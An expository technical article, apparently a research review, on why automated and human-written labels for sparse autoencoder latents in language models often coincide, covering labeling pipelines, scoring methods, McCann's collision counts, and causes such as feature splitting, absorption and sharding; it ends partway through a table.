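# Colliding Labels in Automated Descriptions of Sparse Autoencoder Latents

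## How does a latent get its label, and when do two labels collide?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activations of another model, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to break these activations into pieces that people can study one at a time. Each unit of the SAE is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and an SAE's full set of latents is its dictionary. A dictionary can hold millions of latents, far too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model write a short description, or label, for each one.

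Many of these labels collide, meaning that two or more distinct latents have labels that are identical or that a reader cannot use to tell them apart. McCann (2026) named this problem in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions, so each number mixes many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. An SAE converts this vector into a much longer one that is almost all zeros.

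The computation has two steps. For an activation vector $x$, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the encoder and the decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the entries of the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The encoder turns $x$ into a list of non-negative numbers, one per latent, and the function $\sigma$ makes most of them zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which Google trained on its Gemma 3 models, also zero out any value below a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. A latent fires on a token when its number stays above zero. The basic training objective adds up two penalties, one for a poor reconstruction and one for the number of latents that fire, with $\lambda$ setting the balance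 between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

Written out latent by latent, the decoder is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. When the latent fires, it adds $d_i$ to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) interprets $f_i(x)$ as how much the latent is in use on an input, and $d_i$ as what the latent represents. Two latents can therefore fire on similar texts and still add different vectors. The standard labeling method uses only the texts, as the next part explains.

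The researcher picks the size of the dictionary before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this size from the unknown number of features that the model uses. The smallest SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated have about 4,000 latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, has dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents, 16 to 64 times the length of the activation vector. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, with separate SAEs at three places in every layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token.

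The argument for such large dictionaries is that rare concepts need them. Templeton and colleagues checked which words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latent. A word became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a large sample. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. Even the largest dictionary, where about 65 percent of the latents were dead, had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. Enlarging a dictionary also matters for labels because broad latents tend to split into several narrower ones, as when one "San Francisco" latent became eleven.

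### From cached activations to a one-sentence label

Researchers have used one language model to describe the parts of another since *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 described the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline that does the same for SAE latents at scale.

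Their pipeline starts by running 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in chunks of 256 tokens, and recording where each latent fires. Some latents fire too rarely to provide many examples for labeling. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent per layer fired no more than 200 times in the sample, including 15 percent that never fired.

For each latent, the pipeline then picks 40 stretches of text, each 32 tokens long, in which the latent fires. The choice of stretches changes the label a good deal. For one latent, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of firing strengths produced a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the latent's firing better. For another latent, the strongest examples did better, producing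 a clear label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample produced a vague sentence about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. A vague label may therefore be a result of the sampling and not of the latent itself.

The explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives these 40 texts in one prompt. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Double angle brackets enclose the tokens on which the latent fires, and a list after each text shows how strongly it fires. Under the instructions, the explainer must describe what the examples have in common, must not list alternative readings, and must keep the description "short and concise". The prompt includes a worked example with three texts, in which idioms such as "over the moon" and "than meets the eye" are marked, and the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."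 The last line of the explainer's response becomes the label. This costs about $200 per million latents.

Some labels are much more specific than others. One latent in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B received the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence." One in layer 0 received a label that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns in English. The prompt contains examples for a single latent and no information about which other latents fire on the same texts. The explainer has to find what 40 texts share, but its label doesn't have to differ from the labels of other latents.

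More recent work keeps this design. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that shows the explainer up to 30 examples per latent, each with the firing token and up to 32 tokens before it, and asks for one sentence. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use no example texts as input. They insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model's internal state and train that model to produce the label. This method uses the decoder side of the latent, which example-based labels ignore. But the training targets are labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, and those labels come from example texts. Meng and colleagues filtered the targets for specificity, among other things, which should remove some of the vaguest, but two similar latents may still have had the same target.

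### How pipelines score a label

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should let a reader separate texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it does not. In a 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, showed how a label can be too broad or too narrow, using a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it leads a reader to expect firing on every "stop", while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". Three scoring methods recur in the literature, and in each, a language model called the judge predicts the latent's behavior from the label.

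**Detection.** The judge reads the label and a few texts (five at a time in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline) and predicts whether the latent fires on each one. The detection score is the accuracy of these predictions. The judge does not have to identify where in the text the latent fires.

In **fuzzing**, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some texts the latent fires on the marked tokens, and in others it does not. The score is again the judge's accuracy, but it depends on whether the label identifies the right words as well as the right kind of text.

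In **simulation** scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a score of 0.8.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores can differ sharply for the same label. One label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognize a marked link but could not guess which part of the link the latent fires on. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted their texts. All three scores correlated with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and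 0.59 for detection. But each score measures how well one label fits one latent, and the judge never has to choose between two latents.

### Identical labels, paraphrases and unhelpful differences

McCann gives collision a formal definition. Let $E$ be the function that assigns a label to each latent in a set $\mathcal{F}$. The collision group of a latent $f$ is then

$$C_E(f) = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : E(g) = E(f) \,\}$$

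and $f$ collides when its group has more than one member. The definition is easy to apply, since a program only has to compare strings. It covers just the plainest sort of collision, though, and a reader can be equally stuck with labels that differ on the page. The latents in the examples below are invented.

Some colliding labels are identical strings. One latent fires on the names of the parties in contracts, such as "the Lessee", and another fires on Latin phrases in court opinions. The explainer receives 40 legal texts for each latent and labels both "legal terminology". The two latents fire on almost none of the same tokens, but readers can't tell that from the labels.

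Two labels can collide by paraphrasing each other. One latent fires on "may" and "might" in medical abstracts and is labeled "words expressing uncertainty". Another fires on "maybe" and "I guess" in chat messages and is labeled "terms that indicate doubt". A string comparison treats the labels as distinct, but a reader can't tell from them which latent fires on "the drug may cause drowsiness".

Two labels can differ in meaning without helping a reader tell their latents apart. One latent fires on weather words in forecasts and is labelled "mentions of storms and rain in news articles". Another fires on weather words in reports of past damage and is labelled "weather vocabulary, including wind and temperature". Only the first label refers to news and only the second to temperature, but both latents fire in news articles, and both fire on storms, rain, wind and temperature. The latents differ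 in whether the weather is still to come, which neither label mentions. Given "winds will reach sixty miles an hour by Friday", a reader would lean towards the second label because it includes "wind", but the sentence is a forecast, so it belongs to the first latent.

Nobody can find this last kind of collision by reading labels alone. The same two weather labels would work well if one latent fired only on storms and rain in the news and the other only on wind and temperature readings. Whether a difference in wording helps tell two latents apart depends on what the latents do, so checking it requires texts on which one latent fires and the other does not.

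Uniqueness alone does little to make a label useful. Adding a serial number to every label would remove every collision, but it would not help anyone decide which latent fires on a given sentence.

### Collision, polysemanticity and accuracy

Collision, in which several latents share one label, is easily confused with polysemanticity, an older worry about SAEs in which one latent fires on several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang's example of a polysemantic latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A short label for it will either leave out one of the two or be vague enough to cover both.

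Eliminating polysemanticity would not stop labels from colliding. Suppose a better SAE replaced the Socrates and Los Angeles latent with two latents that each had a single meaning. An explainer could still label both "proper names". McCann makes the general point that even a perfectly monosemantic latent, one with exactly one meaning, can share its description with many others.

Zhang and Wang's ideal is a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, in which no latent mixes concepts and no concept has more than one latent. They look for redundant latents, which break the second condition, by comparing decoder directions. These directions are part of the SAE and don't depend on the labels, so two latents can have colliding labels without being redundant, as the two legal latents above do.

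A label can be accurate without identifying its latent. In a public collection of latents that human experts had labeled by hand, McCann found many with the label "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, one of these fires in algebra contexts and another in scientific and coding contexts, while others predict specific words such as "are" or "were". "Plural nouns" may be a fair description of each, but someone who has only the label cannot tell which of them fired. Since people wrote these labels, the problem is not limited to machine explainers.

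Shared labels cause trouble when someone has to go from the words to the latent, for example by searching a dictionary for a latent to study or by reporting that the model "uses a plural nouns feature" for some task. McCann would read the second claim as being about one of the latents with that label, without specifying which. Paulo and colleagues described a version of this problem before it had a name, citing two reports from 2024 that a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish a latent from others very similar to it. Shared labels matter less when nobody needs the label to identify a latent. Every latent already has an index, such as 34M/31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge latent of Templeton and colleagues, and software that uses the index will never mix up two latents. For a reader who only wants the gist of what is active on a sentence, "plural nouns" may be enough. McCann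 also allows that some shared labels are harmless, for instance where a model carries the same concept through several layers.

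## How often do different latents share a label?

The one detailed count of colliding labels covers labels that people wrote by hand. McCann tallied how many latents carry each label in the public collection with the many "plural nouns" entries, and found that more than four in five latents share their label with another. That share remains fairly reliable after considering where the latents came from, but the group sizes do not. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for machine-written labels.

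### McCann's count

The collection holds latents from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B from Google and Pythia 70M from EleutherAI. McCann reports on 722 of them, which have 235 different labels. 129 of the labels belong to one latent each. The other 106 cover the remaining 593 latents, so 82.1 percent of the latents share a label with at least one other.

The groups are very uneven. Eleven labels cover ten or more latents each, and together they take in 40.3 percent of the collection. These are the fifteen largest groups:

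| Label | Latents | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural NPs (noun phrases) | 19 | 7 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 | 9 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| plural subjects | 18 | 5 |
| singular animate nouns | 18 | 10 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| singular subjects | 13 | 4 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
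| singular gendered animate nouns | 9 | 5 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |
| singular nouns | 8 | 7 |

A site is one component of one layer, such as the output of the attention block in layer 3, and each site has its own SAE.

McCann counts only exact matches, so the collection probably contains more collisions than the count shows. The table lists "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" in separate rows, but a reader probably couldn't use these phrases to tell the 41 latents apart.

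McCann describes 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate entry removed. That makes 746 latents, but the reported sample size is 722, and McCann does not explain the difference. Including the other 24 could not change the result much, because between 79 and 86 percent of all 746 latents would collide, depending on the labels of those 24.

### How far a label narrows the choice

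A latent counts the same toward the 82.1 percent figure whether it shares its label with one other latent or with a hundred. McCann therefore also measures, in bits, how much a label narrows down which latent it belongs to. One bit cuts the number of candidates in half.

Let $F$ be a latent picked at random from the $N$ latents in the collection, let $A$ be its label, and let $n_a$ be the number of latents that carry label $a$. The information that the label gives about the latent is

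$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits a reader needs to identify one latent. For 722 latents, it is $\log_2 722 = 9.50$. The sum is the number of bits the reader still needs, on average, after learning the label.

A label that belongs to a single latent supplies all 9.50 bits needed to identify it among the 722. Ten latents share the label "she", and choosing among them takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so the label supplies 6.17. Another 101 latents share "plural nouns", which supplies only 2.84 bits and leaves 6.66. Averaged over all 722 latents, the labels supply 6.65 bits and leave 2.85. The "plural nouns" group accounts for about a third of what is left.

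McCann summarizes this as labels resolving 70 percent of a latent's identity. That percentage can make labels seem more informative than they are, because bits are logarithmic. A reader who lacks 2.85 bits is as uncertain as someone choosing among $2^{2.85}$, or about 7.2, equally likely latents.

Some of the shortfall would remain even if the annotators had used all their labels equally often. A set of $k$ labels can supply at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or 7.88 bits for 235 labels. So the small number of labels accounts for about 1.6 of the missing bits, and uneven use of the labels accounts for the other 1.2.

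McCann also reports a mean group size of 3.07, which is easy to misread. It is 722 divided by 235, an average over labels, in which "plural nouns" counts once and so does each label that only one latent has. McCann's notation for it, $|C_E(f)|$, refers to the group of a given latent $f$, and a reader might take 3.07 as the answer to a different question: if I pick a latent, how many latents will have its label? That calls for an average over latents:

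$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_f |C_E(f)| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

Each group now counts once for every latent in it, which is why $n_a$ appears squared. The fifteen groups in the table contribute 14,588 to the sum. McCann does not list the sizes of the smaller groups, but they hold 396 latents under 220 labels, with at most eight latents per label. They must therefore add between 918 and 1,338. Dividing the total by 722 gives an average between 21.5 and 22.1, so a latent picked at random belongs to a group of about 22 on average, seven times the reported mean. The "plural nouns" group contributes 14 of those 22, so the average depends heavily on that one label.

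Suppose a reader knows a latent's exact label, has the list of all latents with that label, and picks one at random. The chance of picking correctly from a group of $n_a$ is $1/n_a$. Averaged over latents, this is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_a} = \frac{k}{N} = \frac{235}{722} \approx 33\%$$

Without the label, a reader would have a 1 in 722 chance of picking the right latent, so even these labels help a great deal. But many of the correct picks come from the 129 latents with a unique label. For the 593 that share a label, the reader is right 18 percent of the time, and for those labeled "plural nouns" about 1 percent.

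### Labels from grammar experiments

How far these numbers apply to other latents depends on how the 722 were labeled. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) wrote the labels for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, while studying which latents a model relies on for particular tasks. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are".

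Marks and colleagues found the relevant latents using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each latent, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the latent's activation on one sentence were replaced by its activation on the other. They kept the latents whose effect was above a threshold, which they chose to keep the number to label manageable. A latent that fires equally strongly on both sentences has zero effect, so the method favors latents that respond to grammatical number, though it also picked up some that mark where a relative clause begins or ends.

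They repeated this for four sentence structures. The circuits (the sets of latents and connections that matter for a task) overlap a good deal. In both models, the circuit for sentences with subjects such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85 percent of its latents with the circuit for sentences that have a relative clause between subject and verb.

The other large task was classifying biographies as those of professors or nurses. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, then looked for latents that made it rely on gender. The classifier's circuit had 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They also labeled some Pythia latents involved in narrower behaviors, such as continuing a numbered list.

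These tasks are reflected in McCann's table. Thirteen of the fifteen largest groups have "singular" or "plural" in their label, and the other two are "she" and "he". The thirteen groups hold 307 latents, or 43 percent of the collection. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used contain about 1.9 million latents, so the collection covers roughly one in 2,600, and these were not chosen at random. A random sample from the same dictionaries would probably have a much lower proportion of latents with such labels.

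The difference between the two models leads to the same conclusion. McCann finds that labels supply 61.8 percent of the necessary bits for Gemma and 80.9 percent for Pythia. McCann's explanation is that the collection has more Gemma latents from the same conceptual area, and the circuit sizes support this. If all 470 Gemma latents come from the published circuits, at most 46 come from the biography task, which leaves about 90 percent for verb agreement. The Pythia latents come from a wider mix of tasks.

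One rough test is to remove the thirteen groups and recount. Of the 415 latents left, 286 (69 percent) still share a label, but the average group size falls from about 22 to between 2.6 and 3.7. A reader who guesses within the group is then right 53 percent of the time. Some of the smaller groups may also concern grammatical number, so this does not remove all of the bias. Still, it suggests that collisions are common in this collection outside its main topic, and that the very large groups mostly reflect the choice of task.

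A small sample also understates how many latents share a given label, even if it overstates how typical the label is. If someone labeled the rest of the 1.9 million latents in the same style, the existing groups could grow but not shrink, and the 129 labels that are now unique might not remain unique.

The purpose of the labels also affects how often they collide. McCann treats them as a high-quality stand-in for machine-written labels, and as more careful and varied than a language model would produce. According to saprmarks's GitHub repository for the project, the labels are mainly used to plot circuit diagrams. These diagrams are more useful when they show that many latents do the same job, and each latent's index already identifies it, so the annotators had little reason to word the labels for plural-noun latents differently. Marks and colleagues caution that labels may vary with the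 annotator and the task of interest. When they asked machine learning researchers outside the project to describe latents, a common mistake was to name a topic, such as politics, and overlook the grammar. Those researchers would probably have used the label "plural nouns" less often and produced more collisions of other kinds.

The annotators' notes record some differences that the labels leave out. Seventy latents have a note, and 39 of these notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Adding the notes to the labels would break up some groups, but not most of them. Even if every note made its latent's label unique and also left one other latent as the only one with its label, 453 latents (63 percent) would still share a label.

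### Collisions within one layer

Someone who looks up a latent usually knows its model and layer, so a count that pools two models and many layers could exaggerate the problem.

Pooling the models makes little difference. McCann's percentages imply that a reader who knows the label and the model still needs about 3.4 bits to identify a Gemma latent and 1.5 to identify a Pythia latent. The weighted average is about 2.7 bits, compared with 2.85 when the reader doesn't know the model.

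Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann points out that these collisions must involve distinct latents, since each SAE belongs to one layer. They are also the easiest to resolve, because adding the layer to the label, as in "plural nouns, layer 12", rules out every latent in the other layers.

Collisions within a single site are harder to resolve. All ten latents labeled "she" are at one site, as are all nine labeled "he". Most of the other large groups must also contain such collisions, because they have more latents than sites. The 101 "plural nouns" latents occupy 18 sites, so at least 84 of them share a site with another, the minimum being reached when 17 of the sites have one latent each. The same calculation for all fifteen groups in the table gives at least 239 latents that share both their label and their site with another. That is a third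 of the collection, not counting collisions in the smaller groups.

A reader who knows the site as well as the label guesses correctly more often. The success rate is then the number of distinct combinations of label and site divided by the number of latents. The fifteen largest groups have 102 combinations for 326 latents, so the reader is right 31 percent of the time, up from 5 percent with the label alone. For the whole collection, the rate rises from 33 percent to between 51 and 69 percent, depending on how the smaller groups are distributed over sites.

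These calculations assume that McCann's caption correctly defines the last column of the table as combinations of layer and component. The paper's main text describes the same 18 as layers, spread over four kinds of component. If McCann counted layers, there may be more sites than the table shows and fewer collisions within each. The calculations also assume that McCann counted layer 3 of Gemma and layer 3 of Pythia as separate places.

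### Do machine-written labels collide more often?

McCann did not measure machine-written labels but expects them to collide at least as often as the human ones, and probably more. The argument is that automated explainers see fewer examples than the human experts did, use a narrower range of phrases, and are judged by scores that do not fall when labels collide. No one seems to have published a count that could test this for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) or the other dictionaries on Neuronpedia.

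The argument about scores looks weak for the standard pipeline, which scores labels after writing them and has no step that selects generic labels over specific ones. Researchers could still make labels more generic by adjusting their prompts to raise the average score. Showing the labeler fewer examples may hide what sets a latent apart, but it can also make a label too narrow, as with the "buffer" latent.

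McCann also argues that short labels make collisions unavoidable because there are far fewer of them than there are latents. This is wrong if taken literally, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, though most would be nonsense. The number of collisions depends on how often an explainer reuses the same few phrases, which has to be measured.

Label length affects exact matches. The human labels average 2.98 words, and 73 percent have three words or fewer. Machine-written labels can be much longer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists ten labels from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, and they average about ten words. No two are identical, so McCann's method would find no collisions among them. Several are specific, such as "terms related to gravitational lensing and its effects in cosmology".

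But the same list gives some support to the idea that explainers use a narrow range of phrases. Six of the ten labels end in "contexts". One covers "scientific measurements and units related to energy, concentration, or biological data", and another covers forms of the word "energy" in scientific contexts. A sentence about the energy released by a reaction fits both. Ten labels are far too few to estimate how common such overlap is, but they show how a dictionary could have almost no duplicate strings and still have labels too similar for a reader to tell the latents apart.

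Labels about plurals show the same pattern. Neuronpedia lists "plural nouns and their variations" for a latent in layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, "words related to plural nouns and their suffixes" for one in layer 31 of the same model, and "the plural form of nouns" for one in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o mini wrote all three. A string comparison would treat each as unique, but they come from different dictionaries, so they aren't evidence of how often labels collide within a single dictionary. Some machine-written labels are shorter, such as "plural grammatical markers", which Neuronpedia lists for a latent in the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote that label, and at three words it is about as short as the typical human label.

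EleutherAI reported that explanations from language models are similar to those from people. If so, the human collection may be a fair guide to what machine-written labels mean, though not to how often their wording matches exactly. Zhang and Wang converted machine-written labels into embeddings, which are vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. Pairs of latents with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar labels, with a rank correlation of 0.42. Near-duplicate labels are therefore most likely among latents with similar decoder directions, but the correlation does not measure how many pairs have labels too close to tell apart.

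The size of real dictionaries is a better reason to expect many collisions. In a dictionary with 16,000 latents, each label has over twenty times as many chances to recur as in McCann's collection. But a full dictionary also covers far more subjects than verb agreement and gender. On balance, exact duplicates are probably less common among ten-word machine-written labels than the 82.1 percent McCann found, while collisions through paraphrase or unhelpful detail could be either more or less common.

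Any count would also depend on which model wrote the labels. On Neuronpedia, one GPT-2 Small latent is labeled "general plural nouns" by GPT-3.5 Turbo and described by GPT-4o mini as phrases that refer to the word "all". It might share the older label with many other latents and the newer one with none. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Neuronpedia's default labeler, describe latents differently. Neuronpedia's labels can also change over time, and its interface gives no date or version for them. Two researchers who count duplicates in the same dictionary a few months apart could correctly get different answers.

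## Why do different latents end up with the same label?

Two latents can share a label because they are nearly the same or because the explainer missed the difference between them. Many of the differences are small because SAE training often produces latents with closely related functions, and the standard labeling method makes the explainer unlikely to find them.

### Near-duplicate latents

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "bundles" of latents for noun number and verb number that behaved almost identically. McCann's largest collision groups are about the same topics, so some of the "plural nouns" latents may be near-duplicates too.

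SAE training discourages one kind of duplicate latent. A latent's encoder direction, which is its row of the encoder matrix, largely determines when it fires. Zhang and Wang consider two latents with nearly the same encoder direction, which fire on the same tokens with the same strength $a$. Together they add $a d_1 + a d_2$ to the reconstruction, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their decoder directions. A single latent with decoder direction $d_1 + d_2$ would add the same vector but count only once toward the penalty on the number of latents that fire, so training favors merging the two.

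The basic training objective does not penalize two latents for having the same decoder direction. If they fire on different tokens, merging them would not reduce the number of latents that fire on any token, so both can remain after training.

Zhang and Wang measure how alike two decoder directions are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a pair redundant at 0.7 or above. Across more than 600 SAEs, they found that redundancy tends to concentrate in the latents that contribute most to the total activation. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter by contribution averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active latents overall. Someone who looks up the most active latents on a sentence is therefore especially likely to find ones whose decoder directions are close to those of other latents.

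If two latents fire on the same tokens and add the same direction, any correct label for one is also correct for the other. The other patterns in this part produce similar but not identical latents, which need different labels.

### Splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, as with the "San Francisco" latent that became eleven. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied this splitting by training dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits, while their dictionary of 4,096 had three.

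One of the three latents fires mostly on letters within base64 strings, and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule, but Bricken and colleagues worked out that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Their clue was a token it responded to strongly, "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. An explainer given examples from this latent alone would probably produce the label "base64-encoded strings", which is true of all three. To separate them, it would have to identify which characters activate the first two and decode the examples for the third.

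Split latents can also differ in what they lead the model to predict. One latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A latent in a larger dictionary fires on "the" in writing about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". The label "the word 'the' in technical text" fits both latents, but a better label for each would name its field.

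A latent can split without producing colliding labels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. An explainer would have little trouble telling these apart, because the difference is visible in every example.

The difference between latents is harder to see when it lies in their effect on the next word. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found 114 latents near the end of Gemma 2 2B that promote or suppress next tokens with a particular first letter. They found several for each letter and attribute this to splitting. One latent for C affects a wide range of short tokens and fires on 14 percent of all tokens. Another mainly affects tokens that begin with "cu" and fires on 0.6 percent. "Words starting with C"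 is a fair description of both. An explainer that saw only the texts on which they fire might miss even that, because the relevant word comes next and may not be in the text.

### Absorption

Absorption leaves gaps in what a general latent fires on. In another example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a latent for numerical quantities stops firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has separate latents for them.

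*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses a simple case to show why training rewards this. Suppose the model's directions for "number" and "percentage" are perpendicular unit vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Every percentage is a number, so the activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$ for a percentage, $w_1$ for any other number and $0$ for everything else. Percentages occur with probability $p_{11}$ and other numbers with probability $p_{10}$.

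The dictionary that a person would probably design has a latent for all numbers, with decoder direction $w_1$, and a latent for percentages, with decoder direction $w_2$. Both fire on a percentage. In the absorbed version, the number latent does not fire on percentages, and the percentage latent has the decoder direction $w_1 + w_2$. Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but they differ in the average number of latents that fire:

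$$\text{separate: } p_{10} + 2p_{11} \qquad\qquad \text{absorbed: } p_{10} + p_{11}$$

Absorption therefore lowers the training loss by $\lambda p_{11}$ without making the reconstruction worse. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports the same result in a small trained SAE. In that SAE, the general latent fired only when the specific feature was absent, and the specific latent had also taken on the general direction. The paper found similar gaps in real SAEs, in latents that track the first letter of a word.

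A correct label for the absorbed latent would be "numbers other than percentages". The explainer would probably write just "numbers", because it is shown only texts on which the latent fires and so gets no examples of the exception. If it also described the percentage latent loosely, as "numerical values", the two labels would collide. If it labeled that latent "percentages", the labels would not collide, but "numbers" would still be wrong about every percentage. Labels for absorbed latents need wording like that of the annotators' notes with "except", mentioned earlier.

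### Sharding

Zhang and Wang describe another pattern, which they call sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In their hypothetical example, an SAE has one latent for color near gendered language and others for color in particular grammatical positions, instead of a single latent that fires whenever color is relevant. Only one shard fires at a time, so the reconstruction and the number of latents firing are the same as with a single color latent. Zhang and Wang suggest that training methods that penalize unused latents may favor sharding because it keeps more latents in use.

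A correct label for a shard has to include both the concept and the context, such as "color words near gendered language". An explainer could easily leave out the context and label every shard "color words".

The clearest real case is a pair of latents from a dictionary of 65,536, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives, such as "whose" and the "'s" in "the team's". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (an angle of about 42 degrees), but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21.

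Zhang and Wang ran 192 Wikipedia texts through the model. The first latent fired on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both fired together on 7. Those 7 tokens are 2 percent of the first latent's firings, 12 percent of the second's, and 1.9 percent of the 366 tokens where at least one fired.

They then tested whether the two decoder directions have similar effects on the model's output. They wrote sentence openings such as "The committee's primary" and "His ultimate" and kept the 18 on which neither latent fired. At the last word of each, they added one of the two decoder directions to the model's activations and measured the change in the logit of "aim", the model's raw score for that word coming next. The first direction raised the logit by 0.56 on average and the second by 0.61. Directions from two control latents, which fire about as often but have dissimilar decoder directions, raised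 it by about 0.11.

This is good evidence that the two latents push the model the same way in this setting, but much weaker evidence that they do so in general, because Zhang and Wang measured only one word and chose it after an exploratory search. They also report a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two sets of changes across the 18 prompts. That adds little, since two lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity.

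The labels "the word 'the'" and "possessives before a noun" are short and would distinguish the two latents in this pair. An explainer that labeled both "determiners" would describe what they have in common but omit the difference in when they fire.

Shards are hard to tell from absorbed latents. In the number example, the decoder directions are $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, and their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. That is just high enough for the latents to count as redundant, and the two never fire together. Two shards could produce the same measurements. To tell which case it is, a researcher would have to find out whether one latent's concept is a special case of the other's. The boundary between sharding and splitting is also unclear, because split latents can have similar decoder directions too.

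### How often similar latents fire together

Zhang and Wang also checked how often latents with similar decoder directions fire on the same tokens. For each latent in a pair, they calculated the share of the tokens it fired on that also activated the other latent, and they sorted the pairs into four groups. They did the same for pairs with dissimilar decoder directions (cosine similarity below 0.3), matched for how often the latents fire.

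| Firing pattern | Rule | Similar decoders | Dissimilar decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Both shares at least 80% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One inside the other | Larger share at least 80%, smaller at most 60% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Largely separate | Both shares at most 20%, and at most 10% of all positions in common | 21.5% | 80.0% |
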